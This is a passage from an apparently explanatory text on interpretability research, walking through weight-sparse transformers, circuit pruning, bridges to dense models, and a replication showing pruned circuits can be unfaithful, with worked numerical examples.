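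This makes it less likely that experts are as polysemantic as ordinary MLPs. But *The Expert Strikes Back* measures what a probe can decode, and the truth features in Gemma showed how much that can differ from what a model uses.

Single experts may have many meanings while sequences of experts across layers have only one, as the title of *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) suggests. But a 12-layer model that selects 2 of 8 experts in each layer has 28¹², or about 2 × 10¹⁷, possible paths. If most complete paths occur only once in a dataset, each will seem to have a single meaning because there is only one example of it. A useful path would have to recur in new texts and have the same effect each time.

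### What an open route leaves undetermined

On a given input, an unselected expert contributes nothing to its layer's output, and no value vector passes through a closed attention gate. But selected experts and open gates show only where information could have passed.

In attention, the routes can't identify the units. Suppose a head sends two numbers, x and y, from one position to another, and each stands for one thing. It could send x + y and x − y instead, the same mixtures as in the two-neuron network, and its output weights could recover x and y from them. The attention weights, gates and predictions would all stay the same. An objective that counts only open gates and prediction errors therefore gives both versions the same score, even though the numbers sent in the second are mixtures.

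The same would be true inside an expert if its neurons were linear. ReLU removes most of this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately, so mixing x and y before applying it generally changes the result. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that ReLU improved the reconstruction score far more than the new router did.

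## Weight-sparse transformers and their circuits

An objective that counts open attention gates gives the same score whether a head sends x and y separately or as the mixtures x + y and x − y, but limiting the number of nonzero weights favours sending them separately. If x and y each have their own place in the residual stream, a head needs two weights to read them and two to write them at the other position. Sending the mixtures takes four weights to read, because each mixture draws on both numbers, and four more to separate them again.

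The limit on nonzero weights favors circuits with few connections, but such circuits need not be meaningful. If later layers needed only the sum of x and y, sending x + y would take three weights, while sending x and y separately would take four.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that a dense model approximates the computations of a much larger, untangled sparse network. At OpenAI, they trained weight-sparse language models directly, searched them for the circuits behind 20 small tasks, and then tried to link a sparse model to a dense one.

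### Training with almost every weight at zero

The models are close to GPT-2 in design, and most have 8 layers. The residual stream is typically a list of 2,048 numbers, which the researchers call channels. The training text is Python code that other OpenAI models wrote.

Each training step begins with an ordinary update, which can change every weight, including those at zero. The procedure then keeps a set share of the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and turns the rest into zeros. With room for two weights out of four, a step might look like this:

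before the step: (0.90, 0, −0.06, 0)

after the update: (0.88, 0.01, −0.05, −0.07)

after the cut: (0.88, 0, 0, −0.07)

A connection that has been set to zero can return if a single update makes its weight larger in magnitude than the smallest weight still kept. Training starts with a dense network and gradually reduces the number of nonzero weights allowed, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

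Activations are limited less strictly than weights. A TopK operation keeps the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero wherever a module reads from the residual stream, computes something or writes back. The residual stream itself isn't limited this way. Gao and colleagues also use a normalization that, unlike the one in SoLU models, doesn't subtract the mean, so zeros stay zero.

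One part of the network stays dense, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. It adjusts the prediction according to the last token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise which tokens often follow one another. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than the number of nonzero weights in several of the models. Leaving it dense seems reasonable because it is easy to interpret, but the circuits describe only what the rest of the network adds to it.

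### Finding circuits with learned masks

In every task, the model chooses between two next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with a single or double quote to match the opening quote. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set or "+=" if it is a string.

Gao and colleagues divide the network very finely. A node is one neuron, one number in an attention head's query, key or value, or one channel that a module reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find the circuit for a task, they give each node a mask of 1 or 0. A node with mask 0 stays at its mean activation over the training text, whatever the input is. They then adjust the masks to minimise

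task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c is the price of keeping a node. In the backward pass they use a smooth substitute for the jump between 0 and 1, a workaround like the one for codebooks. The same masks apply to every prompt and every token, which means that one circuit has to serve for the whole task.

They report the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15, or about 86 percent probability for the right token. They ran 256 searches with different settings for each model and task. Learning masks produced much smaller circuits than ranking the nodes by a gradient estimate of their importance.

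At equal pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model had roughly a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model. Some of this difference arises because every nonzero weight between two nodes in a circuit counts as an edge. A dense circuit with ten channels feeding ten neurons has about 100 edges, because nearly every weight in a dense model is nonzero. The same twenty nodes in a sparse model might have only ten or twenty edges between them. A circuit with fewer edges is easier to read, but the factor of 16 doesn't mean the sparse model does the task with a sixteenth as many parts.

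Allowing more nonzero weights improved the models' predictions but made their circuits larger. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller, since the same number of connections then had more possible positions. Longer training also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. The researchers could not keep the circuits this readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and in 2026 Barez and colleagues still describe that as a challenge.

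### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. It works like this:

1. At the opening quote, two neurons in the first MLP write two numbers to the residual stream. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of quote. The other is a quote type, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the quote detector as its key. The head's query is practically constant, so it attends to wherever the detector is high.
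3. The head uses the quote type as its value and copies it to the last token, where the sign decides between the two closing quotes.

Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens and the head's score is 6 at the opening quote and 0 everywhere else. Softmax then gives the opening quote a weight of 0.96. If the quote type is encoded as 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the last token receives 0.96 or −0.96 respectively.

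Gao and colleagues checked parts of this account outside the task. When they held the query constant on all the training text, the loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token (the usual unit of log loss), less than a fifth of the 0.000147 they report for a zero ablation. They also found that, across ordinary code, the channel receiving the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. This is good evidence that the channel keeps one role, but they chose it as a favourable example and say that not all nodes are so clean.

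The two neurons, the key and the value have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues take the small total as a hopeful sign that someone could find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. The circuit explains how the network closes these strings, but its four parts have 32 other edges and may play further roles on other inputs.

### Counting brackets

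In the bracket task, the model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. The researchers describe a circuit that does this by averaging:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket sets three channels in the residual stream, and an attention head in layer 2 adds them up into an "open bracket detector".
2. That head's query is almost zero, so it attends equally to every token so far. Its output is therefore the average of the detector over the text. It writes this average to a channel that the researchers label "nesting depth".
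3. A head in layer 4 turns the average into a yes or no. It has an attention sink, a fixed score that competes with the tokens in the softmax. When the average is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. When the average is high, the tokens win, and the head's output makes the model write two brackets.

An example with invented numbers shows where this should fail. The detector is 1 on each opening bracket and 0 on other tokens. In the layer-4 head, every token's score is 80 times the average, and the sink's score is 14.

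| Prompt | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Attention not taken by the sink | Closing brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | One (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | Two (right) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | 0.86 | Two (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues found both failures. An unmatched bracket in a code comment led the model to close a flat list with two brackets. The whole model, not just the pruned circuit, closed very long nested lists with only one bracket. As the lists grew, the errors tracked the activation of the "nesting depth" channel.

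This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because the researchers had not used these inputs to find the circuit. The circuit predicts errors in opposite directions for the two kinds of prompt, and it predicts which channel should change with them. Errors alone would prove little, since someone who had never seen the circuit might also guess that long lists are difficult. It would be harder to guess the circuit's further prediction that adding eight neutral tokens to the prompt with the stray bracket should lower the average to 0.10 and restore the right answer.

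The failures also show that the channel's label is slightly wrong. On the task's normal prompts, the activation tracks how deeply the list is nested, but the later head responds to the share of tokens that are opening brackets. The two correspond only when the lists have similar lengths and nothing else in the prompt contains a bracket.

Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues reasonably conclude that the weakness is not specific to sparse models. It is less certain that the dense models also average a bracket detector. A dense model could instead keep a proper count that fades with distance, and it would fail on long lists too. To tell the two mechanisms apart, a researcher would have to find the average inside the dense model and change it.

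### How faithful the circuits are by the researchers' own account

Keeping only the circuit gives a low task loss, but this is a weak check because the search selects circuits for low task loss. Testing whether the circuit is necessary is a better check because the search does not optimise for necessity. Gao and colleagues report that ablating only the circuits severely harmed task performance.

A circuit can pass the tests even if it is an incomplete account of the network. On the four-part network from the discussion of faithfulness tests, this search would choose part A. A alone has a margin of 6, compared with 2 for the whole network, so the circuit does the task better than the network does. Without A, the network gives the wrong answer, so A also passes the necessity test. But the circuit omits B and D, which push towards the wrong answer and are also part of how the network works.

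The researchers defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should hurt performance much more often than they help. If so, the method will tend to make a circuit look worse than it is. This is plausible for a circuit proposed in advance, but a search over thousands of nodes can find the exceptional deletions that help.

The researchers have a stronger argument for preferring mean ablation to activation patching. In the task with sets and strings, the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name and differ only in the variable's type. In a simpler version of the task, the researchers traced a circuit in which one head copies the name to the place where the variable gets its value, so that a later head can use the name to find that place. Patching between two prompts with the same name would miss this copying step because it would leave the step unchanged, whereas mean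 ablation removes the name along with everything else.

Gao and colleagues regard some version of causal scrubbing as the proper standard and say that their circuits do not fully meet it. To test how interchangeable activations with the same supposed meaning are, they replaced each node in a circuit with a step function that has two possible outputs. If a node records only whether something is present, this replacement should barely change the task loss.

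Reducing nodes to on and off often worked, though the results were noisy. Some nodes need more than two values. The "nesting depth" channel has three levels, for text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text, which gives recent tokens more attention. Such nodes can still be understandable. Allowing more nonzero weights generally made circuits easier to reduce to on and off but also larger, so the two measures of readability rank models differently.

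In early experiments, the researchers also gave the supposedly irrelevant nodes varying values from ordinary text, as causal scrubbing does. They found this test much harder to pass than mean ablation.

Another concern is that, after pruning, the researchers fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's output. Suppose the full network has a margin of 2 and a pruned circuit has a margin of 0.5. The circuit's loss is 0.47, above the target of 0.15. Multiplying its output by 4 lowers the loss to 0.13, and the circuit passes. It ranks the correct answer higher, but most of the full network's confidence came from the pruned nodes. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this rescaling is principled in general.

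They also rescaled two nodes of the bracket circuit by hand to leave out parts that seemed redundant. One of these parts was an attention layer that amplifies the "nesting depth" channel. They first checked that a linear function of the layer-2 output could replace it. The substitution raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 for removing the amplifier altogether, so most, but not all, of the amplifier's effect was redundant. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition if used freely. The simplification also makes the account smaller, since the six channels in the simplified circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the attention channels and neurons left out of it have another 1,217.

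Many nodes are not monosemantic over all the data. A concept is often spread over several nodes that also have other functions, especially in the harder tasks, although this happens much less than in dense models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found a reliable short description for about 15 percent of the nonzero weights they sampled in one of these sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence against the pruning method.

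### Bridges to a dense model

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Modern chips are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and a few scattered nonzero weights leave those blocks almost empty. Gao and colleagues think this disadvantage is partly unavoidable and that nobody is likely to build frontier models this way. One of their hopes is to train a sparse model that explains part of what an existing dense model does, perhaps only on a narrow but important subject such as deception.

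To try this, they trained a new sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a bridge between the two before every attention module and MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, a linear map followed by TopK, which translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a linear decoder, which translates it back. An SAE has the same form, but here the learned features are also the sparse model's residual stream, so they have to support that model's later computation as well as reconstruct the dense activations.

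Let dᵢ and sᵢ be the two models' residual streams before module i, let fᵢ and gᵢ be the encoder and decoder there, and let y be the dense model's normal prediction. The training loss contains the usual loss for predicting the next token and three more terms, each added up over all the modules:

translation: error(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + error(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)

dense to sparse: KL(y, prediction after running the sparse model from fᵢ(dᵢ))

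sparse to dense: KL(y, prediction after running the dense model from gᵢ(sᵢ))

The error is a normalised squared distance, and KL again measures disagreement between predictions. In the dense-to-sparse term, for example, the dense model processes the text up to module i, the encoder translates its residual stream, and the sparse model runs the remaining modules. If the final prediction differs from the dense model's, training adjusts the sparse model to reduce the difference.

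Each of these hybrid runs switches between the two models only once. Ideally, the models would be interchangeable module by module, in any combination. A 4-layer transformer has 8 modules, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and every extra layer multiplies that number by four. With a single switch, there are only 8 places to go from dense to sparse and 8 to go from sparse to dense. Gao and colleagues describe the single-switch runs as a first-order approximation to the full set. Good results with one switch don't guarantee good results with several, because each translation introduces an error and later translations can compound it.

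### Two steering experiments

To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues changed one channel in a sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. In the quote task, they selected a channel that distinguishes double quotes from single ones. They recorded its activation a on a prompt with a double quote and its activation a′ on the matching prompt with a single quote. Then they ran the dense model on the double-quote prompt and added to its activations, at every token,

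strength × (a′ − a) × w

where w is the vector that the bridge assigns to this channel, corrected for the two models' different scales. A strength of 0 leaves the dense model alone, and a strength of 1 applies the whole difference.

The change was made at the last attention layer of a 4-layer dense model. As its strength increased, the model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply, even though the prompt contained a double quote.

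The other experiment had a weaker result. After "while True" the model should write a colon, and after "return True" it should start a new line. In another sparse model with bridges to the same dense model, the researchers found a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", all of which end in a colon. They gave the dense model a prompt ending in "return True" and steered it towards the channel's activation for "while True". The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than the probability of a single quote had. The researchers consider the edit partly successful.

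These results show that directions from a sparse model can change a dense model's behaviour in the expected way. The evidence is thin, since it covers only two tasks and one dense model, with one hand-picked channel per task. As with the codebook steering, a simpler vector, such as the difference between the dense model's average activations on the two kinds of prompt, might work just as well. Removing the bridge's direction would test whether the dense model normally depends on it.

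Gao and colleagues also compare losses on individual tokens, as preliminary evidence that sparse and dense models behave alike. A sparse model's losses had a correlation of 0.93 with a dense model's, while two dense models that started from different random weights had a correlation of 0.94. So the sparse model has high losses on nearly the same tokens as the dense one. But much of this similarity may come from the text, since a newly invented variable name is hard for any model to predict, whatever its mechanism. Comparing the dense model's losses with those of a very simple predictor, such as one that looks only at the previous token, would show how much of the 0.93 depends on the models being transformers.

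### What a successful bridge would show

The earlier linear network with neurons x + y and x − y can serve as the dense model, and its one-neuron equivalent, m = x, as the sparse model. Both output 2x. An encoder can compute m as half the sum of the dense neurons. The decoder receives only m, so if y is unrelated to x and averages zero, its best estimate for both dense neurons is m. Feeding (m, m) into the dense model's output gives 2m, which equals the original output of 2x.

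Both prediction terms are therefore zero, but the translation error is not, because y is missing. The dense model never uses y, so even a large translation error is harmless here. In another network, the missing part could matter on rare inputs that hardly affect the average prediction. The size of the translation error alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

Steering would also work in this example, because raising m by 1 corresponds to adding 1 to both dense neurons. A successful bridge would therefore show that the dense model contains the sparse model's variables in some form, perhaps as directions across many neurons, and responds to them as the sparse model does. It would not show that the dense model has matching circuits, because its later layers could combine the same variables along many overlapping paths.

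A bridge could also make a dense model look tidier than it is. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread examines an interference weight inside a trained transformer, an effective connection that makes a token more likely after "IN" although the token never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse, and the note attributes it to superposition. A sparse model that reproduced everything useful in the dense model might have no such connection. It would then explain what the dense model has learned to do but omit the errors that interference causes. Gao and colleagues suggest that researchers could use this difference to study which of the dense model's connections are interference, by comparing the model with its sparse partner.

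Other researchers can now train bridges with the code for *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. The model card for *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625* describes a two-layer sparse model with bridges to a small dense model trained on children's stories. The sparse model was trained on 3 billion tokens, and about 1 in 64 of its weights is nonzero.

### Splitting a dense model's own weights

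A different follow-up does without a second network. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a trained dense model and approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit. The unit reads a few input channels through A, computes one number, and writes it to a few output channels through B. A fitting procedure improves one matrix while holding the other fixed, then switches. It keeps only a set number of nonzero entries. The procedure measures errors on the model's own activations, so the approximation is most accurate where the model uses it most.

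Yan and colleagues replaced single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters, far larger than any weight-sparse model in the OpenAI work. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of the smallest GPT-2. Errors built up across the layers, and the loss was 3.90. After further training of the nonzero entries, the loss fell to 3.44. A model they trained from scratch to be weight-sparse, with a similar number of nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, while training the sparse model from scratch took 2.9 billion.

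Yan and colleagues then compared circuits on four tasks. The two models were roughly equal on two. On the other two, removing the circuit from the weight-sparse model had almost no effect or improved its answers, while the factorised model's circuits passed the necessity test on all four tasks. These results favour the factorised model, but the comparison did not use the full OpenAI method. They trained the sparse model without activation sparsity and chose its circuits by a gradient estimate of importance, a kind of ranking that did much worse than learned masks in the OpenAI experiments. They also measured necessity by the fall in the model's average margin, so a model that could barely do a task had little margin to lose.

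The units are closer to the dense model's own computation than those of a separately trained network would be, at least when the approximation is accurate. The further training weakens that link because it optimizes next-token prediction rather than agreement with the original model. Draye and colleagues faced a similar trade-off when they made existing models' attention sparse and ended up with different connections.

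A better approximation of W would still not show that the sparse units are the model's true computational units. Yan and colleagues split one GPT-2 matrix in two other ways, both exact, and found that circuits built from those units needed more edges than circuits built from the sparse units. But the model only multiplies by W, with nothing nonlinear between A and B, so having fewer edges only makes the sparse units a convenient way to describe that multiplication. The neurons in a weight-sparse model's MLP are a less arbitrary choice, because each applies its own nonlinear function.

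## A replication that found unfaithful circuits

On 9 February 2026, Jacob Drori posted *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* on LessWrong, an online forum. Drori did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, mentored by Nick Turner and Jeff Wu. The post reproduces Gao and colleagues' main results on weight-sparse transformers, then gives several kinds of evidence that their pruning method can produce circuits the network doesn't use.

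### Small circuits for three language tasks

Drori trained three sparse models and a dense one on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. Each has two layers, and the sparse ones have between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights nonzero. There were three tasks:

- In the pronoun task, the model should continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she".
- In the two-name task, the pronoun has to match the first name, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him".
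- In the question task, the model chooses between a question mark and a full stop at the end of a sentence.

On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, which makes the agreement with Gao and colleagues more convincing, because a count of edges is bound to be high in a dense model. But the comparison is rough, because the four models differ in their number of nonzero weights.

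The circuits also looked interpretable. In the question task, one attention head has a value that is positive on words like "do" and "can" and negative on pronouns, and it attends more to earlier tokens. Suppose "do" has a value of 1, "you" has a value of −1, and the head gives the earlier word a weight of 0.6 and the later word 0.4. Then "do you" gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and "you do" gives −0.2, so the sign separates a question from a statement. Most readers would probably accept this explanation.

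Drori departed from the original method by setting deleted nodes to zero instead of to their mean activation. This usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss.

### A circuit for something the network cannot do

Drori then changed the correct answers in the pronoun task to "when" for female names and "is" for male names. The prompt "when rita went to the woods," now had to continue with "when". No story would continue that way, so training gave the network no reason to learn this task. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95 percent accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

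The network presumably contains some nodes that respond to the gender of a name and others that affect the probability of "when" and "is". The search only has to keep a suitable few and delete whatever would normally outweigh them. A network with 20,000 nodes has about 4 × 10⁹⁶ possible sets of 30 to choose from. Drori had been worried by earlier reports that masks can make even a network with random weights do a vision task.

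The nonsense circuit is useful as a baseline, because it shows that 30 nodes can reach a low task loss even when the network doesn't do the task. Nobody would mistake it for an explanation, since running the whole network on the same prompts would show that it behaves differently. The real circuit has a third as many nodes, which Drori finds somewhat reassuring, but a factor of three is not much, and harder tasks may need more than 30 nodes. Researchers who report a small circuit could also report how many nodes the same search needs for a scrambled version of the task.

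### How the remaining parts changed

A circuit for a real task can also work differently from the network. In the pronoun task, all the circuit's attention nodes belong to one head. In the whole network, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. But the circuit has none of the head's query or key nodes, so every token gets the same attention score and the head attends to all of them equally.

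The circuit works despite averaging evenly over the prompt because its value nodes are strongly active on names and barely active on other words, so the average comes almost entirely from the name. In a seven-token prompt, a value of 1 at the name reaches the last token as 1/7, or 0.14. If the whole network puts 90 percent of its attention on the name, the same value arrives as 0.9. Someone who studied only the circuit would think the network never has to locate the name.

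Mean ablation of the head's queries and keys would flatten the attention just as zero ablation does, because a key frozen at its mean is the same at every token. It is unclear whether the search could still reach the target loss without those queries and keys.

Drori also compared the activations of single nodes before and after pruning. In one circuit for the two-name task, a node was positive on male names in the whole network but negative on female names in the circuit. With round numbers, the change looks like this:

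| | Male name | Female name | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circuit | 0 | −1 | 0 |

One could defend the circuit by arguing that pruning only removed a constant signal that accompanies every name. The node is higher by 1 for male names in both rows, so it carries gender in both.

The other two examples are harder to excuse. In another circuit for the two-name task, a node's activation at the last token shows whether the first name is female, and the node makes "him" less likely. In the whole network, the node's activation at that token doesn't depend on the first name. In the question task, a node that separates questions from statements in the circuit doesn't do so in the whole network.

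Cancellation would explain how a node can gain a meaning in this way. Suppose a node adds two inputs, u and v, where u is 1 for a female name and −1 for a male one, and v is always −u. In the whole network, the node is always 0. If pruning deletes the source of v, the node then equals u and detects the name's gender.

So a label based on a node's activations in the pruned network may not apply to the unpruned network. The OpenAI test with very long nested lists avoids this problem because Gao and colleagues ran it on the unpruned network.

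### One hundred searches on ambiguous prompts

A circuit can reach a low loss on the prompts used in the search by following a rule that the network doesn't follow. In the two-name task, Drori searched for circuits using only prompts whose two names have opposite genders. Two rules fit those prompts equally well:

| First name | Second name | Right answer | Match the first name | Reverse the second name |
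|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Mia | Leo | her | her | her |
| Leo | Alex | him | him | her |
| Mia | Rita | her | her | him |

The two rules disagree only in the last two rows, and the search used no examples from those rows. Drori ran the search 100 times on one sparse model, changing the starting masks and the order of the data, and kept the 77 runs that reached a task loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule, giving the right pronoun a probability close to zero when both names had the same gender.

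The whole model gives the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender ones. Drori concludes that it must be using the first rule. This is right about the main mechanism, but the gap between the two figures leaves room for a small contribution from the second rule. As a rough illustration, we can treat each average as the probability on a single prompt and convert it to a margin, ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives 2.09 and 1.45. If the second rule adds to the margin when the genders differ and subtracts the same amount when they match, the first rule contributes 1.77 and the second 0.32.

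On this reading, the circuits that fail might be real but minor parts of the network that the search wrongly identified as the whole mechanism. But a margin of 0.32 gives a loss of 0.55, far above the limit of 0.15. To meet that limit, the circuit would need a margin of 1.82, nearly six times as large.

Adding same-gender prompts to the search would probably rule out these circuits. But this would help only because Drori already knew the rival rule, and someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour may not know it.

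### The last normalization as an amplifier

Pruning can provide that extra strength. Before making a prediction, the network normalizes its final residual stream by dividing every number in it by their root mean square. Drori confirmed by measurement that deleting most of the nodes makes the final activation smaller. The network then divides by a smaller number, which magnifies whatever is left.

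Here is an invented example with four channels. The first is the one that favours the right answer.

| | Final activation | Divided by | First channel afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | (1, 5, −5, 7) | 5 | 0.2 |
| Circuit | (0.5, 0.1, −0.1, 0.3) | 0.3 | 1.67 |
| Circuit, original divisor | (0.5, 0.1, −0.1, 0.3) | 5 | 0.1 |

The circuit has lost half of the useful signal, but after normalization the signal is more than eight times as strong as in the whole network. Normalization here makes a small part of a mechanism look like all of it, whereas in SoLU models it restored weak features that a reader would have overlooked.

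To close the loophole, Drori first ran the whole network, saved the number each normalization divides by, and used these saved numbers in the pruned network (last row of the table). Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so a good part of the earlier circuits' small size had come from the magnification.

Freezing the normalization had mixed effects on the two-name task. In the model with a residual stream of 3,072 channels, it produced circuits that did better on same-gender prompts. In the model with 1,024 channels, the circuits did worse, which surprised Drori. The difference could be due to luck with the search settings, which Drori tuned once for each model and task and then used for all 100 runs, so those runs are not fully independent. Frozen circuits may instead reach the required strength by including more nodes that follow the wrong rule, since nothing in the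 prompts favours the right one.

Gao and colleagues use the same kind of normalization, so their circuits could benefit in the same way. They also fit a scale to the circuit's output after pruning, which is another source of magnification that freezing the normalization would not remove. They use mean ablation, which probably helps a little because a deleted node keeps its average value, so the final activation should shrink less.

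### Where the fault lies

Drori blames the pruning algorithm, and writes that the results are little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. This distinction is fair, because a search can assemble a misleading circuit from a network whose real circuits are simple. But the main evidence that those circuits are simple is that pruning finds smaller ones in sparse models than in dense models, and both measurements come from the algorithm Drori blames. Drori suggests finding a better measure of faithfulness, building it into the pruning, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Until someone does this, the sixteenfold difference in edges is evidence of how easily a search can produce a small circuit that does the task, but not of how small the network's own circuit is.

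Drori tried an obvious candidate for such a measure, ranking nodes by how much the task loss rises when each is ablated alone, and checked whether the circuits contained the top 20 or so. Every circuit Drori inspected lacked many of them, but this settled little because the missing nodes were often active on nearly all inputs and had no evident meaning. Drori suspects that they only keep activations in their normal range, as a constant would, in which case an explanation might reasonably leave them out.

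The original work is easiest to defend on the choice of zero ablation. A commenter on the post was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite. Drori now thinks that mean ablation might have produced more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. That is a large circuit for such a simple task. If it is the faithful one, the ten-node version is readable mainly because it leaves so much out.

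The two methods also differ in what the circuit has to compute. An earlier LessWrong post, *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, lists six ways in which ablation experiments commonly vary and points out that the ablation partly defines the task. If deleted nodes are set to their mean over the task's own prompts, those means already supply the information that a name or a pronoun comes next, and the circuit only has to choose which. If they are set to zero, the circuit has to supply that information too. Gao and colleagues use a mean over general text, which should behave much like zero in this respect. By that argument, there is no obvious reason for zero ablation to give smaller circuits, unless it shrinks the final activation more and so gets more help from the normalization. Neither post tests this.

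Another commenter on the replication, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen the same problem in that field. The commenter wrote that with enough nodes to delete, one can get almost any result from very few remaining nodes by deleting important nodes whose effects cancel in just the right way. The proposed fix is the subset test with an adversary.

The commenter also says this makes freezing the normalization unnecessary, and the four-channel example shows why. If the adversary leaves the other three channels unchanged, the final activation is (0.5, 5, −5, 7), the divisor is again about 5, and the useful signal is 0.1, so the circuit has to work at the network's normal scale as well as at the reduced one. A circuit built on the minor rule for pronouns should also fail, because the adversary could remove the major rule and leave a margin of only 0.32. This approach seems promising,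 but neither Drori nor the commenter reports searching a weight-sparse model that way.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) also examines how much a pruned circuit depends on the researcher's choices. Sheng and Fu trained 8-layer transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, at five sparsity levels from dense to 90 percent of weights at zero. Circuits from a dense model and one with 75 percent of its weights at zero appeared to share most of their important attention heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random instead of by a fixed rule. Overlap between groups of connections was low throughout and sometimes close to chance.

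The replication also found some evidence in favour of pruning. Some proofs combine two rules, and the circuits for those proofs contain nodes that are missing from the circuits for either rule alone. Ablating these extra nodes in a sparse model lowered accuracy on the combined proofs but left accuracy on the simple ones mostly unchanged. A circuit can evidently identify parts that matter for a particular ability, even if it doesn't fully explain how the network uses them. These models are far less sparse than OpenAI's, so the result may not carry over.

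### Single weights, tested without a task

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid the search for circuits altogether. They take one nonzero weight at a time and ask when it matters, over the whole range of text the model was trained on. They tested an OpenAI sparse model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's replication, and Pythia-70M, a dense model. For each weight, the procedure is as follows:

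1. Run the model with the weight in place and again with the weight at zero, and collect the tokens where the predictions change most.
2. Show these to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a short Python function that looks at the current token and its close neighbours.
3. Set the weight to zero everywhere except where the rule applies, and see how much of the damage this repairs.
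4. Do the reverse, restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply.
5. Repeat the scoring on text that played no part in writing the rule.

The repair in step 3 is

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L) / (L_zero − L)

where L is the intact model's loss, L_zero is the loss with the weight at zero everywhere, and L_rule is the loss with the weight restored where the rule applies. Suppose L is 2.3400, L_zero is 2.3404 and L_rule is 2.3401. The recovery is 1 − 0.0001/0.0004, or 75 percent. A weight passes if the recovery is at least 75 percent, the reverse step repairs no more than 25 percent, and the rule applies to at most half of all tokens. A rule that applied to a random half of the tokens would repair about 50 percent in both steps, so it would fail.

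One weight in the OpenAI model passes perfectly. Its rule is that the current token is "import" or "from", which begin lines of Python that load other code. Restoring the weight only at those tokens repairs all the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repairs none.

An abstract of the study for an ICML 2026 workshop, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the pass rate on new text as 17 to 35 percent in the sparse models and 5 to 9 percent in the dense ones. The full paper adds a stricter test that repeats the scoring on ten separate samples of text, to remove weights that passed by luck:

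| Model | Passed on new text | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The repeated scoring shows that the dense models lose so much because their scores depend more on chance. In the sparse models, 85 to 90 percent of the variation in scores between weights was stable from one sample to the next. In Pythia, only 47 percent was stable, so about half of the variation in how readable its weights appeared was due to chance.

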